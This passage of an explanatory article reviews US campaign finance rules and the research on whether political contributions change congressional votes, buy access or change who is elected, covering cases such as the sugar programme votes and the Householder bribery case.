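# Do Campaign Contributions Buy Votes, Access or Nothing on Technical Issues?

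## What kinds of political money are there, and where in a bill's life could each matter?

Political money is what people, companies, unions and advocacy groups spend to influence who holds public office and what officeholders do. Private donors pay for most election campaigns in the United States, and many of them want something from the legislators they help elect. For decades, political scientists and economists have tested the common view that contributions buy votes, mostly by studying the US Congress. They disagree about whether the money gets a changed vote, a meeting, some work on a bill, a different person in the seat, or nothing measurable.

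People who want Congress to pass a law, such as advocates of AI safety legislation, can spend a limited budget in two broad ways. Electoral giving is money meant to affect who wins an election or how a candidate regards the giver. Expertise funding pays for research, draft text, briefings, testimony or specialist staff that legislators can use. US law regulates the two quite differently.

### Money for candidates and elections

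A direct contribution is money that a donor gives to a candidate's own campaign. Federal law caps these contributions, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law, adjusts the caps for inflation in odd-numbered years. In 2025-2026, an individual could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*. Primary and general elections count separately, so an individual could give a candidate up to $7,000 across the two, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). Those limits applied until the election of November 3, 2026, and new ones are due in 2027.

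A political action committee, or PAC, is a registered fund that collects voluntary donations and gives capped sums to candidates. An individual may give a PAC up to $5,000 a year. A "multicandidate" PAC, roughly one with many donors and several recipients, may give each candidate $5,000 per election. Other PACs may give a candidate as much as an individual may. Companies and unions may not give candidates money from their own treasuries, but they may set up PACs (Congressional Research Service, *Campaign Contributions and the Ethics of Elected Officials*, 2016). Even a large company's PAC can give a candidate only $10,000 across a primary and a general election. Campaigns must name every donor who gives them more than $200 in a year. They may spend the money on staff, advertising and other campaign costs, but not on the candidate's mortgage or holidays.

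Donors who want to do more than these caps allow have several lawful options. A lobbyist can collect cheques from many people and take credit for the total, a practice called bundling. Campaigns must disclose lobbyists who bundle more than $23,300, according to Nossaman's *Federal Election Cycle Contribution Limits Increased for 2025-2026*. A donor can also give to a politician's leadership PAC, which the FEC's *Leadership PACs* defines as a committee that a candidate or officeholder controls but that is separate from their campaign. Ordinary PAC rules apply, so a supporter who has reached the campaign limit can give the leadership PAC another $5,000 a year. Politicians originally used leadership PACs to raise money for colleagues. Almost every member of Congress now has one, and less than half of the money goes to supporting others, according to LegBranch's *New R Sheet on leadership PACs*.

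Political parties can take far larger sums. An individual can give a national party committee $44,300 a year for its main account and up to $132,900 a year for each of three special accounts, which pay for conventions, buildings and legal disputes. Federal law also limited how much a party could spend in coordination with its candidates until the Supreme Court struck down that limit on June 30, 2026. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court held that government may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of money for official action, or the appearance of it. Preventing a donor's "undue influence" over an officeholder is not a sufficient reason. The caps on what donors give to parties still stand, according to Akin's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*, and a gift that the donor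 earmarks for one candidate still counts towards the donor's cap for that candidate.

Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, and companies that may not give to candidates may give super PACs as much as they like, as Caplin & Drysdale's *2025-2026 Federal Contribution Limits* shows. But super PACs may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. If a campaign asks for an advertisement, or discusses it substantially with the people paying for it, the advertisement can count as a contribution and the contribution limits apply. Super PACs report their donors to the FEC, although a listed donor may be a nonprofit that does not name its own backers. Both AI companies and AI safety groups used super PACs in the 2026 elections.

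### Nonprofits, charities and lobbyists

The nonprofits most useful to political donors are social welfare organisations, usually called 501(c)(4)s after the section of the tax code that covers them. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) sets out the rules. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit for its cause. It may also campaign for or against candidates, as long as this is not its primary activity. The tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has no numerical threshold for "primary". It weighs spending, staff time and other facts case by case, and Congress has repeatedly barred it from spending money to write a clearer rule. Donors may give any amount. The organisation reports the size of large gifts to the IRS but, since 2020, has not had to put the donors' names on the form. Unions and trade associations work under similar tax rules.

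Charities, or 501(c)(3)s, get a better tax deal but much less political freedom. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, but a charity may not support or oppose any candidate, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of what it does. "Substantial" is vague too, but most charities other than churches and private foundations can opt for a fixed scale. Under that scale, set out in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity's annual lobbying limit is 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year on those purposes may spend $250,000 on lobbying. No more than a quarter of the limit may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators, and the charity pays a 25% tax on anything over the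 limit (Political Law Briefing, 2026). Chung cites an estimate that under 2% of eligible charities choose this scale. Private foundations cannot choose it, and generally owe a 20% tax on whatever they spend on lobbying.

Much of the work that informs legislators does not count as lobbying. Chung's examples include nonpartisan research, discussion of broad social issues without reference to specific bills, and testimony that a legislative body has officially requested. A charity could publish a study of how companies test AI models, and send its author to testify at a committee's request, without using any of its lobbying allowance. If the charity urged a senator to introduce a paragraph it had written, that would be lobbying. Tax-deductible money can therefore pay for much of what expertise funding covers, but not for any campaigning.

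Anyone with the money may also hire professional lobbyists, and federal law sets no limit on the fees. The fees pay for someone who knows the staff and has time to follow bills, arrange meetings, write memos and suggest wording. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbyists register and file quarterly reports that list clients, money and issues. The reports do not include which legislators the lobbyists met, so the effect of lobbying is hard to trace.

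### The line between a contribution and a bribe

A contribution becomes a bribe when an official accepts it in return for a specific official act. The bargain may be unspoken, but both sides have to understand it. A donor who gives only hoping for favourable treatment breaks no law. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016, Justia), the Supreme Court unanimously held that setting up a meeting is not, by itself, an official act.

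That last point leaves a lot of room for access, which means time and attention from a legislator or senior aide, not agreement. A federal appeals court, in an opinion that the Congressional Research Service quotes, said that elected officials "commonly consider campaign contributions when deciding how to ration their time". Since 1987, the Senate's ethics committee has told senators not to offer donors special access as an inducement. But a donor who gives and then gets a meeting has normally committed no crime.

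### From agenda to signature

Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills in every two-year term, and few become law. Most fail at the agenda stage, where party leaders and committee chairs decide which bills to take up. These decisions rarely involve a recorded vote. A meeting with a leader or chair could matter at this stage, and so could an earlier election that put a sympathetic person in the chair.

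Drafting comes next, though it sometimes happens earlier. Staff and the chambers' own lawyers turn an aim into legal text. An outside group has its best chance of getting its own wording into the bill at this stage, because later arguments tend to be about the words already on the page. In an AI bill, the definition of which systems the law covers may matter more than the rest of the text combined. The committee may then hold a hearing, where witnesses testify and members question them. The chair's staff choose most of the witnesses, so an organisation with a credible expert, or a contact among the aides, can get a fact or an objection onto the record.

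At mark-up, the committee debates and amends the bill's text. A committee has a few dozen members at most, so one member's vote can decide a clause, and a voice vote leaves no record of each member's position. After mark-up, members propose changes on the floor, leaders trade provisions for support, and the House and Senate have to agree on a single text. Sentences can be added or removed late in this process with little public notice.

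The final floor vote comes only after these steps. It is often a roll-call vote, which publicly records each legislator's position for party leaders, journalists and opponents at the next election to see. One changed vote alters the result only if the margin is very thin. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. At this point, an advocate needs a meeting at the White House more than one in Congress.

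In a criminal case from Ohio, money played a part at nearly every one of these stages. *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, by Sauer, Duva and Roberts, gives the Justice Department's account. FirstEnergy, a power company in financial trouble, paid $2.4 million in 2017 and 2018 to a 501(c)(4) that Larry Householder, a state legislator, had set up. Householder spent part of it on state House campaigns. All but one of his chosen candidates won in 2018, and the winners voted to make him Speaker. He then created a new energy subcommittee, filled it with members he had helped elect, and drafted a bailout bill with the company. When the bill met opposition, FirstEnergy paid about $15 million more over two months while Householder pressed opponents to switch. The bill, worth $1.3 billion to the company, passed in July 2019, and the governor signed it. About $38 million more was spent on stopping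 a referendum to repeal it.

A jury convicted Householder, the judge sentenced him to 20 years, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in April 2026 (Salvatore, 2026, *Top Court Won't Hear Former Ohio Speaker's Bribery Appeal*). One corrupt bargain on this scale doesn't show what ordinary, lawful contributions do, but it does suggest where to look for influence. Much of what FirstEnergy got came before the final vote: a friendly Speaker, a friendly subcommittee and a text it had helped to write. Its money went through an organisation with no contribution cap and no public list of donors. A researcher who compared reported campaign contributions with the final roll call would have missed most of this.

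### The rival answers

If money changes votes, legislators who receive an interest group's money should vote its way on some roll calls where they would otherwise have voted against it. Showing that recipients vote with their donors doesn't prove this, because donors tend to fund people who already agree with them (researchers call this the selection problem).

The claim that money buys access is more modest. It predicts that donors get more meetings than similar people who gave nothing, or meetings with more senior staff, but votes might not change at all. Any effects of these meetings should appear mostly in the agenda, the draft and the mark-up, where a legislator can help a donor without taking a public position.

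Money might instead change who is elected, which would not require any sitting legislator to change their mind. If money works this way, spending should shift the results of some races, most plausibly close ones or ones with little-known candidates, and the winners should behave differently in office from the people they beat.

Political money may also change nothing. A contribution may just be a sign that donor and candidate agree, or the donor may enjoy taking part. Recipients would still regularly vote the way their donors prefer, but removing the money would not change votes, meetings, bill texts or election results. Such donors should also care little about whether the recipient has any power over their business.

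These answers can be true together. One company's PAC might get meetings while another donor gets nothing, and the same money could work on one kind of issue and fail on another. Salience and technical complexity are easy to confuse. Salience is how much attention voters pay to an issue or to one provision of a bill. Technical complexity is how much specialist knowledge it takes to foresee what a provision will do. A clause that removes the import duty on one industrial chemical has almost no salience, yet anyone can see what it does. Millions of voters had strong opinions about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, but few could have predicted how its formulas for insurance markets would work.

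Low salience and high complexity could each make money matter, for different reasons. When an issue has low salience, a legislator can do a donor a favour with little risk of losing voters, so a contribution could have more influence. When an issue is complex, the legislator may not know which vote serves their own aims and will need someone to explain it. That person may be a donor's lobbyist, but could as easily be a university researcher who has never given to a campaign.

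## Why is it hard to tell whether a contribution changed a vote?

When Donald Trump became president in 2017, some people speculated that he would owe favors to the energy companies that had given his campaign nearly $1 million. The economist Jörg Spenkuch, interviewed by Kellogg Insight (2017), wasn't sure the money had changed anything. Trump had backed the energy sector since the start of his candidacy, and nobody knows what he would have done if the companies had given nothing.

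To measure what a contribution did, a researcher would need to know how the same legislator would vote with the money and without it, but only one of those votes ever happens. So researchers compare legislators who got money with legislators who didn't. But donors choose whom to fund, and Kalla and Broockman explain in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) that this selection problem can push an estimate in either direction. If donors fund legislators who already agree with them, money looks more powerful than it is. If they fund legislators whose support is in doubt, money that works can look useless or even harmful.

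### One hundred invented legislators

Suppose 100 legislators are about to vote on a bill that an industry wants. Of these, 45 are supporters who will vote Yes and 40 are opponents who will vote No, whether or not the industry funds them. The other 15 are waverers, who will vote Yes if they get a contribution and No if they don't. Without any contributions, the bill fails 45 to 55. The industry can afford 25 contributions.

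| | Number | Vote without money | Vote with money | Contributions if the industry funds friends | Contributions if it funds the doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 45 | Yes | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| Waverers | 15 | No | Yes | 0 | 15 |
| Opponents | 40 | No | No | 0 | 10 |

If the industry gives only to legislators who already support the bill, all 25 recipients vote Yes, compared with 20 of the other 75 (27%). The correlation between money and votes is 0.64 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one), but the money didn't change any votes, and the bill still fails.

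Now suppose the industry gives to the 15 waverers and to ten opponents it mistakes for waverers. Fifteen of the 25 recipients vote Yes, as do 45 of the other 75 legislators, so the rate is 60% in both groups. The correlation between contributions and votes is zero, yet the money changed 15 votes and the bill passes by 60 to 40. If the industry had also given to ten more opponents without changing their votes, 43% of recipients would have voted Yes, against 69% of everyone else. Contributions would then appear to reduce support for the bill, even though they had won the same 15 votes.

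Comparing legislators who are alike in party, ideology and district can show whether a contribution changed a vote only if the researcher can observe whatever the donor used to choose whom to fund. A lobbyist who has spent a month talking to staff knows which legislators are wavering, but an ideology score doesn't include that information. Weschle (2023) notes in the review *Campaign Finance* that older studies typically relied on coarse controls of this kind.

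### Money that comes later, or never

Even a researcher who knew why each donor gave could miss some of the money's influence. A legislator may help a group because she hopes it will fund her next year, or because she fears it will fund her opponent. Kalla and Broockman compare the usual approach to judging how much guns matter in robberies only from those where someone fired. Suppose the invented industry funded five waverers, and the other ten voted Yes because they hoped to be funded next. Money would have changed 15 votes, but a researcher would record ten of them as votes by legislators who received nothing. A super PAC with a large bank balance might influence a legislator this way without spending a dollar in her district.

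Payment can also follow the vote. Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian (2022) point out in *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* that a group in a strong bargaining position can insist on seeing the vote before it pays. A researcher who stops counting on the day of the vote would then record a paid legislator as unpaid. But counting later contributions would include money from donors who were simply pleased with a vote that nobody bought. In their study of the sugar industry, Grier and colleagues counted contributions from a year before each vote to the end of the calendar year of the vote. Their result held when they stopped counting at the vote.

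### Comparing legislators with themselves

The sugar study compares two similar votes. In 2013, the House narrowly rejected an amendment to cut back the federal sugar programme, by 206 votes to 221. It rejected another in 2018 by 137 to 278, after the industry had raised its contributions to House members by more than half. Grier and colleagues used fixed effects, a method that compares each district with itself to remove the influence of anything that stays the same. If a district had a sugar refinery in both years, the refinery can't explain why its representative voted differently the second time. Their estimate uses only the 93 districts that switched sides. They found that more sugar money made a vote for reform less likely.

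Fixed effects can't remove things that changed along with the money. A representative might have adopted the industry's view for her own reasons, and the industry might have heard and sent a contribution. The sugar industry also concentrated its extra giving on districts where a member who had voted for reform had since left the House. In 32 of these, the new member voted the other way, and contributions had risen by around 300%. Most newcomers belonged to their predecessors' party but could still have had different opinions about sugar. The more convincing test uses only the 53 members who were present for both votes and switched. Sugar money still predicted their votes, although a member who changed her mind before the money came would look the same in the data as one who changed it because of the money.

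Bronars and Lott's *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?* (1997) also follows the same people over time, looking at House members who were about to retire and so had little use for campaign money. If contributions had been holding these members to positions they didn't believe in, they should have drifted away from their donors in their last term, whereas their votes shouldn't have changed if donors had picked people who already agreed with them. Retiring members who had been getting contributions from union PACs lost 84% of them on average, but their votes mostly stayed the same.

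This test assumes that retiring members knew they were free of their donors while they were still voting. Members whose announcement dates Bronars and Lott could find announced their retirement about 12 months before the election on average, about halfway through a two-year term. Survey evidence suggested that members privately decided about eight months before announcing, which supports the assumption, but some decided late. A retiring member may also keep voting with donors in the hope of a job in a donor's industry. Bronars and Lott checked for this, but they had career information on only 27 retirees. Union and corporate money also disappeared together, so members could have lost opposing influences at the same time and left their votes unchanged. Bronars and Lott tested for this and found no sign of it.

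A bigger problem is that the retirement test measured votes using scores from groups such as unions and taxpayers' associations, which rate each member from 0 to 100 on how often they vote the group's way. One of these scores covered as many as 430 votes in a term. If a member had sold one of those votes and then stopped selling, their score would change by less than a quarter of a point. The test is therefore much better at detecting a member who changed their whole voting record to suit donors than one who did a single valuable favour.

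Legislators can also lose power without leaving office. When a party loses a lot of seats in an election, it gets fewer places on committees, and some of its members lose theirs. Powell (2014), in *Money in Exile*, used these removals to study what donors were paying for. The removed members hadn't chosen to leave, and presumably had much the same views as before. If the industries that a committee regulates stop giving to members who have just been forced off it, the likely reason is the lost committee place. Those industries did cut their giving, and moved the money to new committee members from the other party. The test is fair only if nothing else made the removed members less attractive to donors at the same time. Their party's bad election could have done so, so the best comparison is with party colleagues who kept their committee places.

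Fouirnaies and Hall (2016), in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, similarly followed state legislators as they joined and left committees, using records from all 99 state chambers. Tracking the same legislators over time helps separate the money that a committee seat attracts from the money that ambitious or well-connected people attract anyway. But both designs measure donors' behaviour. They show that donors thought a committee seat was worth paying for, though donors can be wrong about that.

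### Narrow wins and narrow losses

If a candidate wins by a handful of votes, luck probably decided the race. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Spenkuch, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describe using this to study nearly 3,000 companies and 19,000 elections. They looked at races in which a company had funded only one of the two candidates, and compared share prices after the company's candidate barely won with share prices after its candidate barely lost. Both groups of companies had chosen to fund one candidate in a close race, so selection should not bias the comparison. The method assumes that only luck separates the bare winners from the bare losers, and that investors can recognise and price whatever a company gains from having a candidate it funded in office.

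Fowler and his co-authors found no benefit to the companies, and could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $300 million, so a tax clause worth $200 million could easily escape notice. Close races may also be unusual. *Betting on the right horse*, a study of House elections from 1974 to 2024, finds that closeness itself can draw in corporate money. Fowler and his co-authors therefore ran a second test, using changes in betting odds during uncertain Senate races, and got nearly the same answer. *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) applied the close-election method to special elections, which fill seats vacated mid-term, and found a gap of 1.7% to 6.8% of company value. The result seems to depend heavily on which elections or companies are studied.

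Even a clear gain would be hard to interpret, because a company that funds candidates who already favour its industry benefits when they win, whether or not the contribution influenced them. Share prices also don't show which favours a company received. Some researchers use a narrower outcome. Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto (2026), in *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections*, looked at close mayoral races in Brazil and counted the public contracts that politically connected firms won.

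*Vote Buying in the US Congress* (Matter, Roberti and Slotwinski, 2019) looks for bought votes in the margins by which bills pass or fail, which avoids having to guess any legislator's private opinion. If a bill is three votes short, a group that wants it to pass will pay the three waverers who need the least persuading, then stop, because a fourth vote adds nothing. If the bill is 60 votes short, the group will keep its money. Groups that behave like this turn narrow losses into narrow wins, so there should be unusually many narrow wins, unusually few narrow losses, and more donations around the wins. Matter and colleagues found all three patterns in House votes from 1990 to 2014, and donations were higher even in the days before the vote.

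The method assumes that without vote buying, neither the number of bills nor the amount of donations would jump at the threshold for passage. Matter and colleagues recognise that the number of bills might jump for other reasons, since legislators who expect a bill to lose may postpone it or trade votes with each other to save it. They argue that neither of these would make donations jump at the same place. This is open to doubt, because party leaders may try hardest to rescue the bills that donors care about most. Narrow wins would then attract more money than narrow losses even if the money changed nobody's vote. The method can also miss real influence. In their own model, a group that doesn't know which legislators are wavering can still shift votes, but it can't aim for a bare majority, so no jump appears.

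### Leaving it to chance

A randomised experiment deals with selection directly, because chance decides who gets what. Kalla and Broockman ran one with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that was asking 191 House members' offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who had agreed to attend was a political donor. The group sorted similar offices into threes and randomly chose one office from each three. The email to that office described the visitors as "local campaign donors", and the emails to the other two called them "local constituents". The offices told that the visitors were donors offered meetings with senior people more often.

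Because the offices were split at random, the wording is the only systematic difference between the two sets of offices. It's less clear how the offices understood that wording. Neither email claimed that the visitors had given to that particular member, and Kalla and Broockman accept that an office might have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the issue. The experiment also covered only one party, one group and one bill, which the House never voted on. A similar experiment on votes would mean handing out real contributions by lottery before a contested vote, which would be difficult to organise and legally risky.

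### What a roll call leaves out

Even if they worked perfectly, most of these designs would miss a lot of influence, because they look at recorded votes, and favours are easier to hide elsewhere. Weschle points out that donors and politicians both prefer influence that nobody notices, and changing one or two sentences of a bill in committee can be worth a lot to a company while meaning nothing to most readers. Suppose the 100 invented legislators are now considering a bill that would hurt the industry. The industry contributes to the committee chair, who adds a sentence exempting its products. The industry then no longer cares whether the bill passes, and all 100 members vote as they would have anyway. A study of the final vote would find no effect, even though the industry got the exemption it wanted.

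Bills that never reach the floor produce no recorded vote to study. In many legislatures a rules committee helps decide which bills get there and on what terms, and donors seem to understand this. Fouirnaies and Hall found that joining the rules committee raised a state legislator's contributions from interest groups more than joining the committees that handle spending or tax. If a donor's money helps keep a bill the donor opposes off the floor, the legislators who would have voted on it may never have to take a position.

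## Do contributions change how legislators vote?

Researchers have tested whether contributions change votes on hundreds of bills and still disagree. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002; published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2003), the most influential sceptical review, covered nearly 40 articles on PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In about three out of four cases, contributions either had no statistically significant effect (none clearly distinguishable from chance) or seemed to reduce support for the donor's side. The review concluded that legislators' votes "depend almost entirely on their own beliefs" and on what their voters and party want.

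### Counting the same studies differently

The one-in-four figure refers to individual estimates, although the summary at the start of the review presents it as the share of studies supporting the idea that money buys votes. One article can contain many estimates. An article by Janet Grenzke produced 100, of which six were significant, while an article on health legislation produced one, which was significant. The review has full tallies for 34 studies, and the result depends on how one adds them up.

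| Way of counting | Support for vote buying |
|---|---|
| All 472 estimates together | 26% |
| Average of the 34 studies, each with equal weight | 51% |
| Studies with at least one supporting estimate | 88% |

The first figure is low largely because four big studies supply more than half of the estimates, and only 13% of their estimates support vote buying. The last figure overstates the evidence for vote buying, because a researcher who runs 100 tests will probably find at least one that supports it.

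If money had no effect and the studies had no other flaws, about 2.5% of the 472 estimates, or 12, would still be statistically significant in the expected direction. The actual number is 124. Chance doesn't explain that many, but the selection problem might. Ansolabehere and colleagues point out that most of the studies didn't control for factors such as the strength of the donor's industry in a member's district, which could explain both the votes and the money.

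Negative results are also hard to interpret, because a study can miss a real effect if it covers too few votes or measures the money badly. Suppose four studies each estimate that money helps, and each estimate is 1.3 times its standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty. An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so a reviewer would record four negative results. But averaging the four estimates halves the standard error, so the combined estimate is 2.6 times its standard error and is significant.

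Grier and colleagues cite two replies to the sceptics from 2005, a literature review by the economist Thomas Stratmann and a meta-analysis by Douglas Roscoe and Shannon Jenkins, which combined estimates from earlier studies. Both found evidence that contributions and votes are related. But combining studies doesn't remove a bias that they share. If every study overstates the effect because donors give to legislators who already agree with them, the average will overstate it too, and will seem more certain.

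### What happens as the controls get tighter

Ansolabehere and colleagues also ran their own regressions, which are better evidence than their count. They used the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, gave House members from 1978 to 1994. The Chamber picks 12 to 20 bills in each two-year Congress and scores members from 0 to 100 on how often they vote its way. The table shows how much the score changed with extra PAC money in three kinds of comparison.

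| Comparison | Extra $60,000 from corporate PACs | Extra $50,000 from union PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the same party with similar districts | +1.9 points | −5.7 points |
| The same district over time | +0.4 points | −2.2 points |
| The same member over time | +0.1 points | −0.7 points |

The first comparison, the kind most earlier researchers made, shows a modest effect of money. Most of that effect disappears when each district serves as its own comparison, and nearly all of it when each member does. If the Chamber scores 20 bills, one changed vote is worth five points, so an effect of 0.1 points would mean about one changed vote for every 50 members who each received an extra $60,000. That estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores from five other groups, including the AFL-CIO union federation and the League of Conservation Voters, gave similar results.

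Ansolabehere and colleagues also tried to isolate the part of a member's PAC income that was unrelated to the member's opinions. Members in close races need more money, and committee chairs attract more of it, so they used facts like these to predict each member's contributions and then compared the predictions with votes. This made the estimated effect of money even smaller in the simplest comparison, and corporate money was now associated with slightly less support for business. The method works only if being a chair or facing a close race doesn't affect votes in some other way, which is doubtful because a member in a close race has good reason to vote more carefully.

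These regressions make it hard to believe that corporate PACs as a group were buying members' general loyalty to business. They are much less informative about individual favours, because total corporate money includes gifts from hundreds of companies, most of which probably had no interest in most of the scored bills.

### Retiring members and repeat votes

Ansolabehere and colleagues noted that two recent papers had compared the same members over time and reached opposite conclusions. Bronars and Lott, who studied the retiring House members described earlier, found little evidence that contributions change votes. They followed 661 members who served at least two terms between 1977 and 1990, of whom 91 retired. Retiring members' total PAC income fell by an average of $73,650 in their last term (in 1982 dollars), while the average member's rose by $14,670 from one term to the next. The largest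 change in voting that Bronars and Lott associated with the fall was 1.9 points out of 100, and most of their estimates were below one point.

Bronars and Lott also looked separately at retiring members who had lost more than half of their union money. If unions had been buying votes, these members' AFL-CIO scores should have dropped. The scores rose by 0.14 points, but the standard error was 2.58 points, so the true change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of five points to a rise of five. In some congressional terms the AFL-CIO score covered only 13 votes, which made each vote worth nearly eight points. Bronars and Lott therefore couldn't have distinguished no change from a five-point fall, which would mean about six in ten of these members each voting with the unions one less time.

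Bronars and Lott found two exceptions. When retiring members lost money from a pro-defence group's PAC, their score from that group fell by 1.36 points for every $1,000 lost. A handful of members who had relied unusually heavily on conservative PACs also became less conservative. The pro-defence result matches one group's money with the same group's score, which Bronars and Lott considered the strongest kind of comparison, but it disappeared when they controlled for how early each member had announced their retirement. Gregory Wawro's 2001 panel study, which used repeated roll-call votes, is another prominent null result.

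In *Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?*, Stratmann (2002) compared two House votes, in 1991 and 1998, on repealing the Glass-Steagall Act, the Depression-era law that separated ordinary banking from the securities business. When the contributions that members received from the interested industries changed, their votes tended to change with them. Junior members responded more than senior ones, and contributions from rival industries partly offset each other.

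Rivalry between industries may explain why some other studies find no effect. According to American Banker's *Special Interests Created a Logjam On Glass-Steagall, Economists Say*, an earlier study by Stratmann and Randall Kroszner found that banks gave to House Banking Committee members who repeatedly voted their way, while insurers and securities firms gave to members who sided with them. They blamed this for more than 20 years of deadlock. If banks and insurers each give a member $10,000 but want opposite votes, the member's vote may not change, and a researcher who added the gifts together would record $20,000 of financial-industry money with no effect.

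Stratmann's result still rests on two votes seven years apart. Republicans won control of the House in between, which could have changed the two parties' positions in different ways. Banks would also have had an obvious reason to fund members who came to support repeal for other reasons.

A later study, the Roosevelt Institute's *Fifty Shades of Green* (2017), also looked at members who changed sides on financial regulation. They were House Democrats who had supported the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened regulation after the financial crisis, and later voted to dismantle parts of it. On five votes from 2013 to 2015, each $100,000 from the financial sector raised the odds that a Democrat would side with the banks by 13.9%, according to *Incentives matter congress wall street edition* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. This is a small effect for a lot of money,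 since an extra $100,000 would raise a Democrat's chance of siding with the banks from 25% to about 27.5%.

The Roosevelt Institute study also found that members who left the House at the end of 2014 were much more likely to side with the banks, whereas Bronars and Lott's retiring members hardly changed how they voted. The Roosevelt Institute result is weak evidence for the power of contributions, though, because departing members have little use for campaign money. They may have wanted jobs in finance or stopped worrying about what their party and voters thought.

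### Bills that barely pass

Matter and colleagues studied the results of 12,404 House votes rather than the choices of individual members. Results just above the threshold for passage were about 80% more common than results just below it. In election years, when members most need money, results just above the threshold were about three times as common as those just below, while other years showed no clear gap. In the four weeks on either side of a vote, House members received about $190,000 a day more when the bill narrowly passed than when it narrowly failed.

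The timing is the most suggestive part. In election years, the extra money arrived from about ten days before the vote until the day after, and then again from 15 to 24 days after. Matter and colleagues think donors may have motivated members first and rewarded them later. They also ran several checks that a coincidence would probably have failed:

- The gaps appeared for bills on subjects such as farming, energy and banking, where organised interests are active. They didn't appear for bills on subjects such as civil rights and education.
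- Donations of less than $100, which are unlikely to be attempts to buy anything, showed no gap.
- In election years, members who voted Yes received more around narrow wins, but members who voted No didn't.

However, the amount of money is hard to explain with their theory. An extra $190,000 a day for eight weeks comes to about $11 million per narrow vote. In their model, an interest group pays only the few wavering legislators it needs. With PAC gifts capped at $10,000 per member, a group that needed four could give them $40,000 in total. About 275 such groups would all have to give the maximum to account for $11 million.

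Much of the extra money is therefore probably unrelated to buying the vote in question. Matter and colleagues can't tell which bill a donation was for, so they link each vote to all the donations that House members received in the surrounding weeks. Close votes may just tend to succeed when members are also raising a lot of money. Dropping the votes from October to December of election years didn't change the results, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. The study is decent evidence that money and narrow wins go together, but it doesn't show how much a vote costs.

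### The sugar votes

The sugar industry is an easier case to interpret because the money came from one industry and the votes concerned one programme. The federal government keeps US sugar prices up with import quotas, production limits and loans, which costs consumers $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year. That is only about $10 per person, so few consumers have a reason to organise against it. The House narrowly rejected cuts to the programme in 2013, and rejected them by a wide margin in 2018 after the industry had raised its contributions.

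Grier and colleagues found that the sugar industry contributed $5.24 million to sitting House members in 2018. Almost nobody gave money on the other side, and Hershey, Mars and Mondelez, the three largest US confectionery companies, gave only $152,900 between them. Many companies that use sugar had already adapted by moving production abroad or switching to corn syrup.

Of the 93 districts that switched sides between the two votes, 79 moved towards the industry and 14 moved away from it. Grier and colleagues estimated that a representative from one of these districts had about a 75% chance of voting for reform if they received no sugar money, and about a 20% chance if they received $15,500. This is a large effect for a modest sum, since the industry gave an average of about $12,000 per House seat in 2018.

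The estimate leaves out nearly four in five districts because they voted the same way both times or lacked a comparable pair of votes. Some of their representatives would have opposed the sugar programme whatever the industry gave them. The 75% and 20% figures describe people whose votes were unusually easy to change, and $15,500 isn't the price at which a typical member would switch.

The Dodd-Frank votes give another reason to be cautious about the sugar estimate. It implies that $15,500 moved the odds from three to one in favour of reform to four to one against, a twelvefold change, whereas in the Dodd-Frank study $100,000 changed the odds by 14%. Sugar votes could well be cheaper, since most members have no sugar growers in their districts and few voters care, but a gap this large suggests that the two studies aren't measuring the same thing.

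Sugar contributions rose between 2013 and 2018, but something else may also have turned the House against reform in that period, and its effect could look like an effect of the money. Grier and colleagues controlled for members' ideology, seniority and committee, and for the age, education and income of their districts, but they don't list a separate control for the year. This is less of a problem in their test on the 53 members who were present for both votes and switched sides. Those members all gained about five years of seniority, so the seniority control should absorb any shift that affected everyone. But 47 of them moved towards the industry and only six moved away, so the test depends on whether contributions grew more for the 47 than for the six.

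The sugar industry may also have funded members who were already moving toward its position. In 2013, the confectionery companies spent about as much on lobbying as the sugar industry did, but by 2018 the sugar industry was spending almost twice as much as they were. If it sent more lobbyists to the members it funded, some of the apparent effect of contributions could be due to a better-argued case.

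Contributions that arrived after the vote don't explain the result, which was still significant at the 1% level without them.

This is good evidence that contributions changed some votes on sugar, but weak evidence of how many. The industry's extra money got it a safer margin but didn't decide whether the programme survived, because the industry had already won in 2013. Grier and colleagues suggest that a safer margin may have been the aim, since a group that wins by only a few votes invites its opponents to try again.

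Contributions may have decided an earlier sugar vote, on a 1985 amendment. The industry won 267 to 146, but Stratmann estimated in a 1991 study that it would have lost 203 to 210 without its contributions. Ansolabehere and colleagues, who describe the study, doubt the result because the return on so small an outlay would have been so large that other industries should have rushed to copy it.

### Broad scores and narrow votes

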